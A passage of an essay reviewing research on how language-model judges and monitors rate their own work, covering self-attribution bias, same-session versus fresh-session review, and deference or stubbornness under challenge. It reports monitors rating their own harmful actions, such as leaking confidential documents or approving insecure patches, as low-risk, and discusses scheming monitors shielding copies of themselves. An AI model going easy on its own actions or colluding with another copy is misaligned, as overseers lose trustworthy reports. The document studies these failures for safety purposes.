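In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins, Wang and Roger asked models to score an action, usually a patch (a set of changes to a program), in one of three formats. In the baseline format, the patch is in a user message at the start of a new conversation. In the same-turn format, the model writes the patch and scores it within a single response. In the previous-turn format, the patch is in an earlier assistant message, and the user then asks for a score. They define self-attribution bias as a more favourable score in either of the last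 two formats than in the baseline.

They report results for ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. The main tasks were:

- Correctness of code. Models wrote patches for real software issues from SWE-bench, a collection of programming tasks, and scored how likely each patch was to be right. The tests that come with each issue supplied the true answer. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.
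- Security of code. The experimenters planted comments in the program files, apparently from the project's maintainers, that recommended unsafe practices. They kept the patches in which a model had followed the bad advice, and asked for a risk score and a decision on whether to approve the patch.
- Use of a computer. In 200 prepared scenarios, models rated actions such as clicking a link in a suspicious email. In another set, a model under threat of replacement handled company email and could leak confidential documents.

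They also ran smaller tests on essays, stories and multiple-choice questions.

For correctness, Khullar and colleagues report how well the scores separate patches that pass the tests from patches that fail. They use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect scoring 1. AUROC fell from 0.99 at baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The judge thus ordered about one pair in nine wrongly in the same-turn format, compared with about one in a hundred at baseline.

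Khullar and colleagues at one point call Claude Sonnet 4 the monitor, but according to the caption to their plot of the scores, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 was in GPT-5's scores alone. That result covers one model on one task, although they report some kind of bias in the scores of every model they tested, in at least some settings.

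The drop came mainly from failing patches. When the patches were its own earlier output, GPT-5 raised its scores for failing ones more than for passing ones. A judge that raised all scores equally would still rank the patches correctly, and a developer could correct for it by setting a higher passing threshold. Here the scores are inflated most where the generator has made a mistake, which undermines the evaluator's independence.

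On the security task, the bias made models up to five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted advice. In the same-turn format, models could still see the planted comment while rating the patch, so some of that leniency may come from the comment itself rather than from authorship. Some scores in the email scenarios reversed completely. For example, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 at baseline, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own previous action. Across the computer-use tasks, reversals toward leniency were five to ten times as common as reversals toward strictness.

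The judge and the patch stay the same while the format changes, so the usual objections to studies of self-preference don't apply. A preference for the patch's style or a failure to understand a hard problem would affect the baseline equally. In an online forum discussion of their paper, *Self-Attribution Bias: When AI Monitors Go Easy on Themselves*, Khullar and colleagues add that models showed almost no leniency toward their own patches at baseline. Jin and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that sharing weights was enough to make a model accept more of its own wrong answers, even in a fresh session. Both groups counted accepted errors on questions with known answers, while the forum reply concerns average scores for patches, which could have hidden a difference confined to the failing ones.

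Telling the model who wrote a patch had very little effect on its scores. Khullar and colleagues put the same insecure patches in user messages and labelled them as the model's own work, as another model's work, or not at all. Each model's average scores usually stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Almost all of the bias therefore comes from the patch's position in the conversation (implicit authorship) rather than from a statement of who wrote it (explicit authorship). A developer who removes the author's name from a patch but leaves the patch in an assistant message will leave most of the bias in place. Because the labels varied only in user messages, the experiment doesn't show whether a disclaimer, such as a note that another model wrote the patch, would cancel the bias in an assistant message.

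Khullar and colleagues also found no consistent change in the bias when they varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do on the security task. Where the bias did weaken, they suspect it was an accident of the setup, because the reasoning behind a patch disappears from the conversation before the model rates it. A patch that depended on long reasoning may then look less like something the model would have written.

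### What a test on fixed examples misses

Developers normally test a monitor by labeling a set of examples as good or bad and checking how well the monitor's scores match the labels. The examples usually come from people or other models, which makes this off-policy evaluation. Khullar and colleagues found that it often fails to detect the bias. When the assistant message contained patches from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99. In deployment, the monitor would instead rate what the same model had just produced. In this on-policy evaluation, AUROC was 0.89 or 0.92.

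If the caption is right, that comparison changes the judge as well as the source of the patches. A grid of model pairs gives cleaner evidence. Each model rated its own patches and the other models' patches, both at baseline and when they were made to look like a previous turn. The shift in ratings between the two formats was largest when the same model wrote and judged the patches, and it was often small or absent otherwise. This also answers the objection that the baseline prompt merely sounds stricter, because a stricter prompt would lower the scores for all patches, not just the judge's own.

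A drop of a tenth in AUROC may sound tolerable. Its effect on approvals can be much larger. Suppose the scores of passing and failing patches each follow a normal distribution with the same spread σ. If the averages are d·σ apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 3.29σ. With a threshold halfway between the averages, the monitor accepts 95% of passing patches and 5% of failing ones. An AUROC of 0.89 corresponds to 1.73σ. If the whole loss comes from higher scores for failing patches, the same threshold now lets through 46% of them. Real scores are whole numbers and needn't follow a normal curve, so this shows only the possible scale of the damage. But the developer would have no warning of it, because the threshold looked safe on every example in the test set.

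The riskier formats are tempting because a follow-up question in the same conversation is easy to write and takes less computation, since the system can reuse its work on the earlier text. Khullar and colleagues think the failure is fairly easy to avoid by copying the action and its record into a new context. They advise anyone who still uses the follow-up question to test the monitor on its own live output.

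Khullar and colleagues also compare the result with scheming, which AI safety researchers worry about. A scheming model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. As a monitor, it might recognise a harmful action as the work of another copy of itself and choose not to report it. The models in these experiments very probably weren't scheming, yet their monitors went easier on actions that looked like their own. Khullar and colleagues conclude that evidence that a model isn't scheming doesn't guarantee that its monitor will report its actions, and that a monitor's failure to report them isn't in itself evidence of scheming. A scheming monitor could presumably recognise its partner's work in a new context too, so moving the action to a new context, the simple remedy for self-attribution bias, might do nothing against scheming.

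### Inserted text and the model's own text

Tsui found a large bias using mistakes the models had never made, but Khullar and colleagues often found a bias only when the model had produced the work itself. Both studies placed text the model hadn't written in the assistant message, so their results appear to conflict.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. It left uncorrected more than half of the trivial mistakes that Tsui inserted into its answer. But if the caption is right, it distinguished good patches by GPT-5 from bad ones almost perfectly when they appeared as its own previous turn.

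The task is a more likely reason. Khullar and colleagues' judge is asked directly about one particular object, whereas Tsui's models were asked nothing and Chen and colleagues' models were asked broadly about all of their reasoning. A model may tend not to start checking text in its own message, or not to single out a part of it. "Rate the patch above" requests a check and specifies what to check. The rating itself can still be lenient, and that leniency seems to depend on something the model picks up from the work. If so, the studies measure two different failures, and asking for a verdict removes only the failure to check. This would also explain why reasoning models have almost no blind spot in Tsui's tests while extra reasoning does little for self-attribution bias. A direct test would ask models to score each of Tsui's inserted mistakes, but there doesn't appear to be one.

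It is unclear which cues the model responds to. In the previous-turn format, Khullar and colleagues reinserted a patch that the model had written in an earlier run, so any sign that the patch is the model's own must be in the text itself. Panickssery and colleagues found that most models could hardly identify their own writing from a single sample, but a resemblance could affect a model's scores even if the model can't report it. The model would probably make the same choices again, and nothing in the patch would conflict with the idea that the assistant wrote it.

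Some of the off-policy results fit this idea. When Khullar and colleagues presented fixed essays as the models' own, only three of the ten models shifted in their own favour on average. The other seven became harsher, Gemma 3 27B by 2.4 points. But the bias did appear in the prepared computer-use scenarios, where no model had chosen the action. An earlier paper on the same bias, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), describes models that had to click a phishing link and then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. One possible reason is that an essay's style can make it look like another author's work, whereas a click on a link is the same whoever makes it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the computer-use tasks differ from the essays in other ways.

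Another weakness is that only the correctness task had an outside standard of truth, so the other tasks treat the baseline score as the right answer. A reader of the forum post noticed that nearly all the models scored GPT-5's patches no higher than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, which is odd if the scores track quality as well as an AUROC of 0.99 suggests. The approval figures come from patches in which the model had already followed bad advice, so they don't measure how often a model would approve insecure code in ordinary work. The newest models in these experiments date from August 2025.

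The conversations were also very short, and most contained one request, one piece of work and one question about it. A coding agent in real use may write a patch, run it, read the errors and revise it over hundreds of messages. When the context fills up, the system may replace older messages with a summary. Khullar and colleagues didn't test whether the bias builds up over such a history, or whether it persists when the monitor has only a summary of what it did.

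## Review in the same session and in a fresh one

A model often reviews its own work at the end of a long session, with the request, its drafts and its explanations still in view. In March 2026, Song Tae-Eun proposed an alternative called Cross-Context Review, in which the user copies the finished work into a fresh session and asks for a review there. Song first reported that this beat every arrangement that gave the reviewer more context, but later withdrew part of that claim.

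### Four reviewers, four amounts of context

Song used 30 pieces of work in Korean, of which ten were Python functions or classes, ten were technical tutorials and ten were presentation scripts. According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them all and then, in separate sessions, planted five errors in each: a false fact, a contradiction, something that would fail in real use, something a reader would misunderstand, and an omission. For example, one error planted in a function that counts business days made it exclude Sundays but not Saturdays.

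The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions:

- In a same-session review, the reviewer saw the full history of the conversation that produced the work.
- In a second same-session review, it also saw its own first review. The new instruction asked it to look again, especially at parts it hadn't pointed out before.
- With the prompt and the work, a fresh session received the user's original request and the result.
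- With the work alone, a fresh session received only the finished piece. This is Cross-Context Review.

Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reviewer that saw the work alone reported 4.5 problems on average, of which 1.4 matched one of the five planted errors. That gives a precision of 1.4/4.5, or 31%, a recall of 1.4/5, or 28%, and an F1 of about 29%. Song calculated F1 for each review before averaging, so the published figures differ slightly:

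| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 in runs 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% | 37.2, 25.0, 23.7 |
| Full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% | 25.7, 28.6, (19.4, excluded) |
| Prompt and work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% | 23.8, 20.8, 26.9 |
| Full history and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% | 18.7, 22.5, 23.9 |

The single same-session review found slightly more of the planted errors than the fresh session did. The fresh session had a slightly higher F1 only because it raised fewer false alarms, which saves a developer time.

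### The withdrawn comparisons

Song's first version tested only run 1, in which the reviewer that saw only the work led the others by 11.5 to 18.5 points. That reviewer didn't come first in either of the other runs.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) excluded the third run of same-session reviews after an audit of the records. In that run, 92% of the descriptions of findings also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output. The run also had the lowest score of the three. Excluding it raised the average for same-session review from about 24.5% to 27.1% and cut the fresh session's lead from about 4 points to 1.5. The exclusion is easier to trust because it weakened Song's own claim.

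A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. Making three comparisons raises the probability of getting a low p-value by chance, so Song applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one. The lead over a second same-session review stayed below the customary threshold of 0.05, with an adjusted p-value of 0.004. The leads over the reviewer with the prompt and over a single same-session review did not, with p-values of 0.057 and 0.26. The conclusion depends on whether the doubtful run, 30 reviews of uncertain origin, is excluded. With it included, the p-value for the single same-session review was 0.021 before correction, and the same method would have put all three comparisons below 0.05.

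The first version's claims still appear in two of Song's follow-up papers. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) repeats the original p-value of 0.008 for the lead over same-session review. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites the experiment as part of its evidence that effective verification requires separate sessions, a claim the revised figures don't support.

### How much the surviving result shows

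Run 1 also accounts for almost nine tenths of the fresh sessions' average lead over a second same-session review. The gap was 18.5 points in run 1, 2.5 in run 2, and slightly negative in run 3. The fresh sessions matched 56 of the 150 planted errors in run 1, 37 in run 2, and 29 in run 3. If each error were an independent trial, the drop from 56 to 29 would be about 3.5 standard errors, so something besides chance probably changed between the runs. Song's test averages the three runs for each piece of work, so it can't show whether one run was unusual.

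Another problem is that Song told the model to concentrate the second review on parts it hadn't mentioned. Song evidently scored the second list by itself, since the two lists together matched more errors than either did on average. A reviewer that followed the instruction would therefore leave out errors it had already reported and lose credit for them. A developer cares about how many errors the two reviews find together. In run 1, the two same-session reviews together matched 53 of the 150 planted errors. Song also paired fresh-session reviews from different runs. Those pairs matched between 45 and 64 errors, so the same-session pair was in the middle of the range.

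A second review can lower F1 even when it shares no context with the first. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 30 pieces again, always in fresh sessions. One review scored 37.6%, while the combined findings of two independent reviews scored 26.3%. Recall rose from 52.9% to 62.0%, but the number of findings doubled, and most of the extra ones were false or repeated. Song counts repeats against precision, which explains part of the fall in F1. Removing the repeats and recalculating F1 from the average counts narrows the gap from about 10 points to 6. Accepting only findings that appeared in at least two of three fresh reviews gave 39.3%, the best result in the study.

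Two other arrangements in that paper gave the second reviewer some shared context. In one, the reviewer saw questions generated after the first review, and in the other it also saw an author's answers. They scored 29.3% and 30.3%, better than two independent reviews but worse than a single review. The answers also distracted some reviewers. In one pilot case, three of the four new findings were criticisms of the author's answers rather than errors in the work. Telling reviewers not to do this reduced the false alarms only slightly.

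Song's later analysis tests more directly whether a fresh session makes a critic more independent. It compares the errors found by two reviews using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of errors both found divided by the number at least one found. The average similarity was 52.2% between two fresh-session reviews, 61.8% between two same-session reviews, and 59.9% between a fresh-session review and a same-session one. Song sees no clear sign that removing the session history changed which errors the model found. One would expect this result if most of the critic's blind spots came from its weights.

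### Scoring, language and missing records

A program scored each finding against the planted errors and counted two or more points as a match. Naming the same line as a planted error earned three points, so a finding could count as correct even if it described the wrong problem. Shared keywords and the right error type also earned points. A finding about a real defect that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm. Nobody checked the program's matches by hand.

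The keywords came from Korean descriptions of the errors, but many of the fresh-session reviews were in English. The revised report describes these reviews as English and the same-session reviews as Korean, but Song later counted only 20 English reviews among the 30 from the first fresh-session run. The program may have given English reviews too little credit, which would lower the fresh-session scores. The model may also have reasoned better in English, which would raise them. The experiment can't separate these effects.

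In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song used Korean instructions and a matching program that handled Korean word endings better. The score for a single fresh review of the same material rose from 28.6% to 37.6%, more than the gap between the best and worst of the original four conditions. Song attributes the rise to the new program, but that can't be the full explanation, because the average number of findings per review also rose from 4.5 to 9.3, and a matching program doesn't change how many findings a reviewer writes. The score rose from 24.5% to 44.6% for tutorials but fell from 40.7% to 35.4% for code.

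The records are not enough to establish what changed. The original reviews ran through a coding tool, and the session that controlled the experiment copied their findings into structured files. No raw output or record of the prompts the reviewers actually received survives. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. Song calls the remaining records unverified rather than known to be clean.

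Song's experiment is also limited by its use of planted errors. They let an experimenter count what a reviewer missed, but they aren't mistakes the generator made while trying to do the work correctly. There was therefore little chance of seeing a misunderstanding persist from writing to review, which is the main reason to distrust a critic with the same history. The self-correction blind spot Tsui measured gives some reason to expect a fresh session to help with such mistakes, but Song's experiment can't confirm it.

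Every review in the comparison came from one model, and other models may behave differently. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that having a model review its own draft had opposite effects for Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5. The paper attributes this to Claude Opus 4.7 checking its work more thoroughly while writing, which left a reviewer less to find. Claude Opus 4.7 took 86.2 seconds per task, compared with 38.5 for Codex GPT-5.5.

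No one appears to have independently replicated Song's four conditions, and related experiments give mixed results. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), the best design with an independent reviewer gained 9.5 points on one benchmark, compared with 6.0 for the best design in which agents recheck their own work. On another benchmark the gains were almost equal, at 6.6 and 6.2 points. *Adversarial Review* (2026) found that one or two separate reviewer calls gave no clear gain on coding problems over self-refinement or a single attempt with no review.

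### Giving the reviewer the original request

Song's revised report still suggests that knowing the original request slightly harms a review, but the evidence is weak. The reviewer given the request scored 4.8 points lower than the one given the work alone, but the adjusted p-value was 0.057 and the order reversed in run 3. The same-session reviewer also saw the request, along with everything else in the session, and scored higher on average than the reviewer given only the request and the work. The instructions that included the request also told the model that an AI had written the work, so the request was not the only difference.

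Results from other models are also inconclusive. When Song withheld the request, F1 rose from 24.0% to 27.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 26.8% to 29.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but barely changed for GPT-5.4 (32.3% to 32.1%). Song didn't test these differences for significance. If failed calls count as reviews with no findings, the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from 3.0 points to 0.9.

Seeing the request could plausibly lead a reviewer to reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often do this when asked to judge code against its requirements. Such false alarms would lower precision, but they wouldn't explain why the reviewer with the prompt in Song's experiment also found fewer of the planted errors.

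The experiment was also poorly suited to showing a benefit from shared context, because a reader can spot a wrong date or a contradiction without knowing what the user asked for. The reader needs the request when the work is coherent but does the wrong thing, as in the earlier invoice example.

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, tested this kind of error directly. The title refers to a Google workflow in which one session drafts a software design with a person and fresh sessions review it. Farrag took 47 public design documents and planted nine defects in each:

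- Three were omissions of a decision that the developer and the drafting model had agreed on.
- Three contradicted a requirement stated only in the conversation. One document, for example, gave commands five minutes to expire when the agreed limit was 60 seconds.
- Three were visible in the document itself, such as a count that didn't match the list beside it.

An Opus model reviewed every document in fresh sessions, sometimes with the document alone and sometimes with a scripted drafting conversation as well. It found these shares of the defects:

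| Type of defect | Document alone | Document and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted decision | 62.4% | 94.8% |
| Conflict with the conversation | 0.2% | 98.3% |
| Visible in the document | 88.4% | 87.5% |

The figure for conflicts is near zero because Farrag discarded any conflict that a reviewer could detect from the document alone, so the findings are in the other two rows. Seeing the conversation helped the reviewer catch about one more omitted decision per document, and any loss on visible defects was small. After adjustment for scoring errors, the difference on visible defects was 0.6 points, with an interval from 3.3 points in one direction to 4.7 in the other.

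Farrag's scoring is also more convincing than scoring by a keyword program. Models from three families judged whether each finding described a planted defect. When tested on findings whose correct labels were known, they recognised 3,362 of 3,384 true matches and wrongly accepted 26 of 2,256 false ones. However, these test findings were constructed, and no independent human judges labelled the reviewers' own findings.

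Farrag's experiment favoured shared context because the scripted conversation stated each agreement clearly and the errors were in the document. If the drafting model had misunderstood the developer and defended its mistake at length, the reviewer would have received that defence along with the facts. The reviewer also hadn't written the document it reviewed. The prompt presented the conversation as its own, but Khullar and colleagues found that such statements hardly affect a model's scores. The experiment therefore supports giving a critic the user's decisions, but it doesn't show that a model can safely review its own work in the session that produced it.

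### Length as a rival explanation

A same-session reviewer has more to read than a fresh one, which could explain a difference between their reviews even if the same-session reviewer isn't biased toward its own work. Models tend to use information less reliably as their input grows, an effect known as context rot. Song estimates that a fresh review takes about 5,000 tokens, while a typical working session contains 50,000 or more.

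The two explanations call for different remedies. If length is the problem, a developer could give the reviewer a short extract from the conversation, including the generator's reasons, and lose little. If the problem is the generator's account of its own work, even a short extract could mislead the reviewer. Padding a fresh session with an unrelated conversation of the same length could separate the two explanations, but Song didn't test this. The average scores don't fit the length explanation well, because the reviewer with the prompt and the work had a short context and still scored lower than the one with the full history.

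To test the effect of length, Farrag expanded the conversations for 15 of the documents from roughly 2,000 words to about 10,000, keeping the same agreements. The reviewer's detection rate for omitted decisions fell by 4.4 points (95% interval from a fall of 11.3 to a rise of 2.5). It still found 92% of them, about 24 points more than with the document alone, so a moderately long history needn't spoil a review. But many coding sessions are much longer than 10,000 words, and Farrag's conversations contained no reversed decisions or agreements buried in a tool's output.

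Experiments with agents suggest that content matters as well. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, independent reviewers that saw only an agent's changes produced a gain of 21.2 points, while reviewers that saw its trajectory, the record of its steps, produced 13.2. When the reviewers also had to inspect the result visually, the gains were 23.8 and 21.6 points, respectively. The inspection narrowed the gap from 8 points to 2.2 without shortening the trajectory. One likely reason is that reviewers with the trajectory had been relying on the agent's record instead of checking the result.

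## Deference and stubbornness when a model sees whose answer it is judging

A critic that can see the conversation can also see which opinions in it are its own. Suppose it rejects a draft and the generator replies that the draft was right. The critic's next prompt contains both its own verdict and the generator's defence. The critic may stick to its verdict just because the verdict is its own, or drop it just because the generator objected. Researchers have found both errors, sometimes in the same model.

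### An answer in view and an answer hidden

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. In a second message, they reported another language model's answer and accuracy and invited Gemma to reconsider. They had invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer, and could set its accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. Gemma could see its original choice in half of the conditions, while in the rest it was replaced with "xx". They tested each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations of advice, accuracy and visibility.

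Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when it couldn't see its first choice, and in 13.1% when it could. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases with its first choice hidden and 39.2% with it visible.

The change rates exaggerate the stubbornness somewhat, because a model that answers again without seeing its first choice will sometimes pick the other option by chance, and because keeping an answer is sensible when no new evidence has arrived. Confidence is better evidence of stubbornness. Kumaran and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities Gemma gave to the two options, rescaled to match how often it was right. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma's average confidence was almost exactly right if its first choice was hidden but 21 percentage points too high if the choice was visible, even though seeing the choice gave it no new information about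 the city.

Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, and they ruled out simple copying as the cause. When they replaced Gemma's answer to a trivial question with the wrong one, Gemma changed it in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its own answer was visible. The bias disappeared when they told Gemma that the answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

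That last test helps answer a question Khullar and colleagues left open, whether a disclaimer can cancel self-attribution bias in an assistant message. The paper lists changes only to the user's message, so the answer apparently stayed in the assistant's, and the disclaimer worked. But the answer was a single letter, which can't reveal its author through style as a patch can. The new message also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which may by itself have made Gemma more likely to change the answer.

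The bias extends beyond Gemma and questions about latitude. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, also kept their answers more often when they could see them. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on tasks adapted from human studies and found that models acting as evaluators may favour their own initial choices.

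### Too much weight on disagreement

Gemma also gave way too easily. Let p be its confidence in its first choice and a the adviser's stated accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives the confidence Gemma should have afterwards:

p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.7, the result is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so Gemma should become less sure but keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if p is less than a. The same threshold applies if the two models share some of their errors, because when they disagree on a question with two options, exactly one is right, and the more accurate model is more likely to be right.

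Gemma's actual thresholds, when it couldn't see its first choice, were much higher:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of | It should have switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

In the 50% row, the message stated that 50% was random chance, so the objection had no evidential value. It still reversed most answers that Gemma held with less than 77% confidence. Across all accuracies, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far. Kumaran and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences makes models too deferential, but they point out that ordinary sycophancy should also inflate the effect of supporting advice, which they didn't find.

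Gemma's deference and stubbornness partly cancelled out. Under opposing advice, its confidence was 30 points too low on average when its first choice was hidden, but only about 9 points too high when the choice was visible. A developer who deletes a critic's earlier verdict but leaves in the generator's objection could therefore make the critic worse. Seeing its earlier answer made little difference to GPT-4o, which switched under opposing advice in 83.8% of cases when the answer was visible and 87.9% when it was hidden.

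Kumaran and colleagues have since published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with the same two biases as its main findings. The task is still very different from criticizing an essay or a program, because Gemma had only its own memory to check against and the advice included no reasons.

### The same argument as a rebuttal and as an option

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied objections that come with reasons. They gave eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, multiple-choice questions on medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects. They then paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. They balanced the pairs so that the original answer was right in about half of them and the conflicting answer was right in the rest.

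In the conversational condition, the model received the challenger's reasoning as the user's next message. In the judging condition, it received the question and both answers in a single message and had to choose the more accurate one. Seven of the eight models adopted the challenger's answer more often in conversation, though the difference for DeepSeek-V3 was not statistically significant. Llama-3.3-70B adopted it 86.0% of the time in conversation and 56.5% when judging, and GPT-4.1 did so 36.2% and 26.5% of the time. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which adopted it 37.6% of the time in conversation and 46.1% when judging.

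Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the objection contained and how casually it was phrased. The averages across the eight models were:

| Form of the challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Rebuttal with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Rebuttal with half of the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% |
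| Formal rebuttal with the answer alone | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C" | 75.7% | 92.9% |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a switch from a right answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy, and the reverse progressive sycophancy. An objection to a right answer is mistaken, so any reasoning it contains leads to a wrong conclusion. Adding such reasoning to a formal rebuttal raised the share of right answers abandoned from 16.4% to 45.2%. So a generator is more likely to persuade its critic to accept a bad draft if it defends the draft at length than if it only disagrees.

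The models responded to the quality of the argument to some extent. Kim and Khashabi had Gemini 2.5 Flash score the reasoning in 319 pairs on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.9 points higher than the original when the model switched, and the original scored 2.6 points higher when the model kept its answer.

Still, the bare assertion that "the answer should be C" was the most persuasive challenge. It contains no more evidence than the formal rebuttal that gave only an answer, which persuaded far fewer models. Part of the difference may be that models treat the casual sentence as an instruction and follow it to satisfy the user, whereas the formal version asked for an assessment.

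How much harm this does depends on how often the critic was right to begin with. In the balanced sample, the models ended up with the right answer about as often after judging side by side (62%) as after a full rebuttal (61%). But suppose a critic starts out right in 80% of its disputes with a generator. If the rates in the table still hold, it would end up right in about 66% of them after judging side by side and 57% after a full rebuttal, compared with 80% if it ignored the objection.

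Kim and Khashabi recommend putting the dispute to the model as an evaluation task in a new session. Their results support that advice but don't show which part of the change helps, because the judging condition changed three things at once. The objection no longer came from the user, the model's answer no longer appeared as its own earlier turn, and the model was explicitly asked for a comparison. Even then, models gave up almost a third of their right answers. Weaker models also tended to face stronger challengers, so comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons between conditions.

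### Debate with the names removed

In both of these experiments, the model was told whose answer was whose. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed that information from multi-agent debate. In such a debate, several model calls answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The ordinary prompt labels one answer as the agent's most recent opinion and the other as another agent's. The anonymous prompt lists them as two agents' opinions, in random order.

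Choi and colleagues looked at cases in which an agent and its peer had disagreed, and defined two rates:

Conformity = P(new answer = peer's old answer | old answers differ)

Obstinacy = P(new answer = own old answer | old answers differ)

The gap between them, Δ, is conformity minus obstinacy. A positive value means that the agent follows its peer more often than it keeps its own answer. The agents in the main experiment were copies of one model, so on average neither answer deserves more trust, and an unbiased agent should have a Δ of zero. Choi and colleagues derive this from a model of belief in which an agent adds a weight wⱼ to the peer's answer and wᵢ to its own. If α is the agent's prior belief in each answer and A is its total belief after the update, then

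Δ = [(α_peer − α_own) + (wⱼ − wᵢ)] / A

The first difference averages out between identical agents. The second is the identity bias, and anonymous answers should make it zero.

The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-32B. With labels, the agents adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept their own in 19.2%. Without labels, the rates were 51.2% and 48.8%, so the gap between them, Δ, fell from 0.608 to 0.024. The paper's summary gives the benchmark as MMLU, but the experiment used only its 272 professional medicine questions. All four rates are exact multiples of 1/125, so they probably come from about 125 disagreements, in which case chance alone could shift the anonymous gap by about 0.18 in either direction. The fall is far too large to be chance, but the claim that anonymity removed the bias completely is less certain.

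Labels pushed agents toward their peers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. This deference can be shallow. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama-3.1-8B agent had correctly attributed an infant's diarrhoea to a temporary lack of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer also argued for a problem with milk sugar but chose the letter for fructose intolerance. The agent repeated its own correct reasoning, noted the peer's opinion, and switched to the wrong letter. It kept the right answer when it saw the same two opinions without labels.

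Anonymity also made agents less likely to follow peers who were right. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, it reduced the rate at which wrong peers overturned right answers by 64.3% and the rate at which right peers corrected wrong answers by 14.9%. This does more good than harm unless the peer is right in most disagreements. Labels can help if they identify a real expert, but the agents used them poorly. Qwen2.5-7B agents followed a peer labelled as a doctor in 52% of disagreements and one labelled as a general assistant in 64%, though both were about 80% accurate.

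The effect of the labels is hard to isolate in this experiment because the order of the opinions also differed between prompts. The ordinary prompt always put the agent's own opinion first and the peer's last, while the anonymous prompt shuffled them. Some of the deference may therefore have been a preference for whatever the model read most recently. Shuffling the labelled opinions too would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of order.

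### When the content gives the author away

Removing a name doesn't help much if the model can tell from the text who wrote it. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 often could when it saw two summaries together. In an anonymous debate, the model also sees the answers together.

Of the 20 gaps that remain without labels, ten are negative and ten are positive, with an average of about −0.02. If agents recognised their own answers and favoured them, most of the gaps should be negative. Mistral-7B is a possible exception, with a negative gap on all four benchmarks, the largest being −0.157 on school maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B has an equally large negative gap on the medical questions, but its other three gaps are positive.

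This is weak evidence that anonymity is enough, because agents built from the same model write alike. An agent that recognised its own style would recognise it in both answers and have no reason to prefer either. Choi and colleagues also tried agents with different assigned roles, such as doctor and programmer, and the remaining gaps were small and favoured the peer. But those agents still shared their weights. Pairing a critic and a generator from different developers would be a much harder test, and they don't report one.

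Hiding who wrote an answer can stop a critic from deferring to a label, but the critic can still miss mistakes that it would have made itself, as happened in Jin and colleagues' fresh-session tests.

### Longer exchanges and newer models

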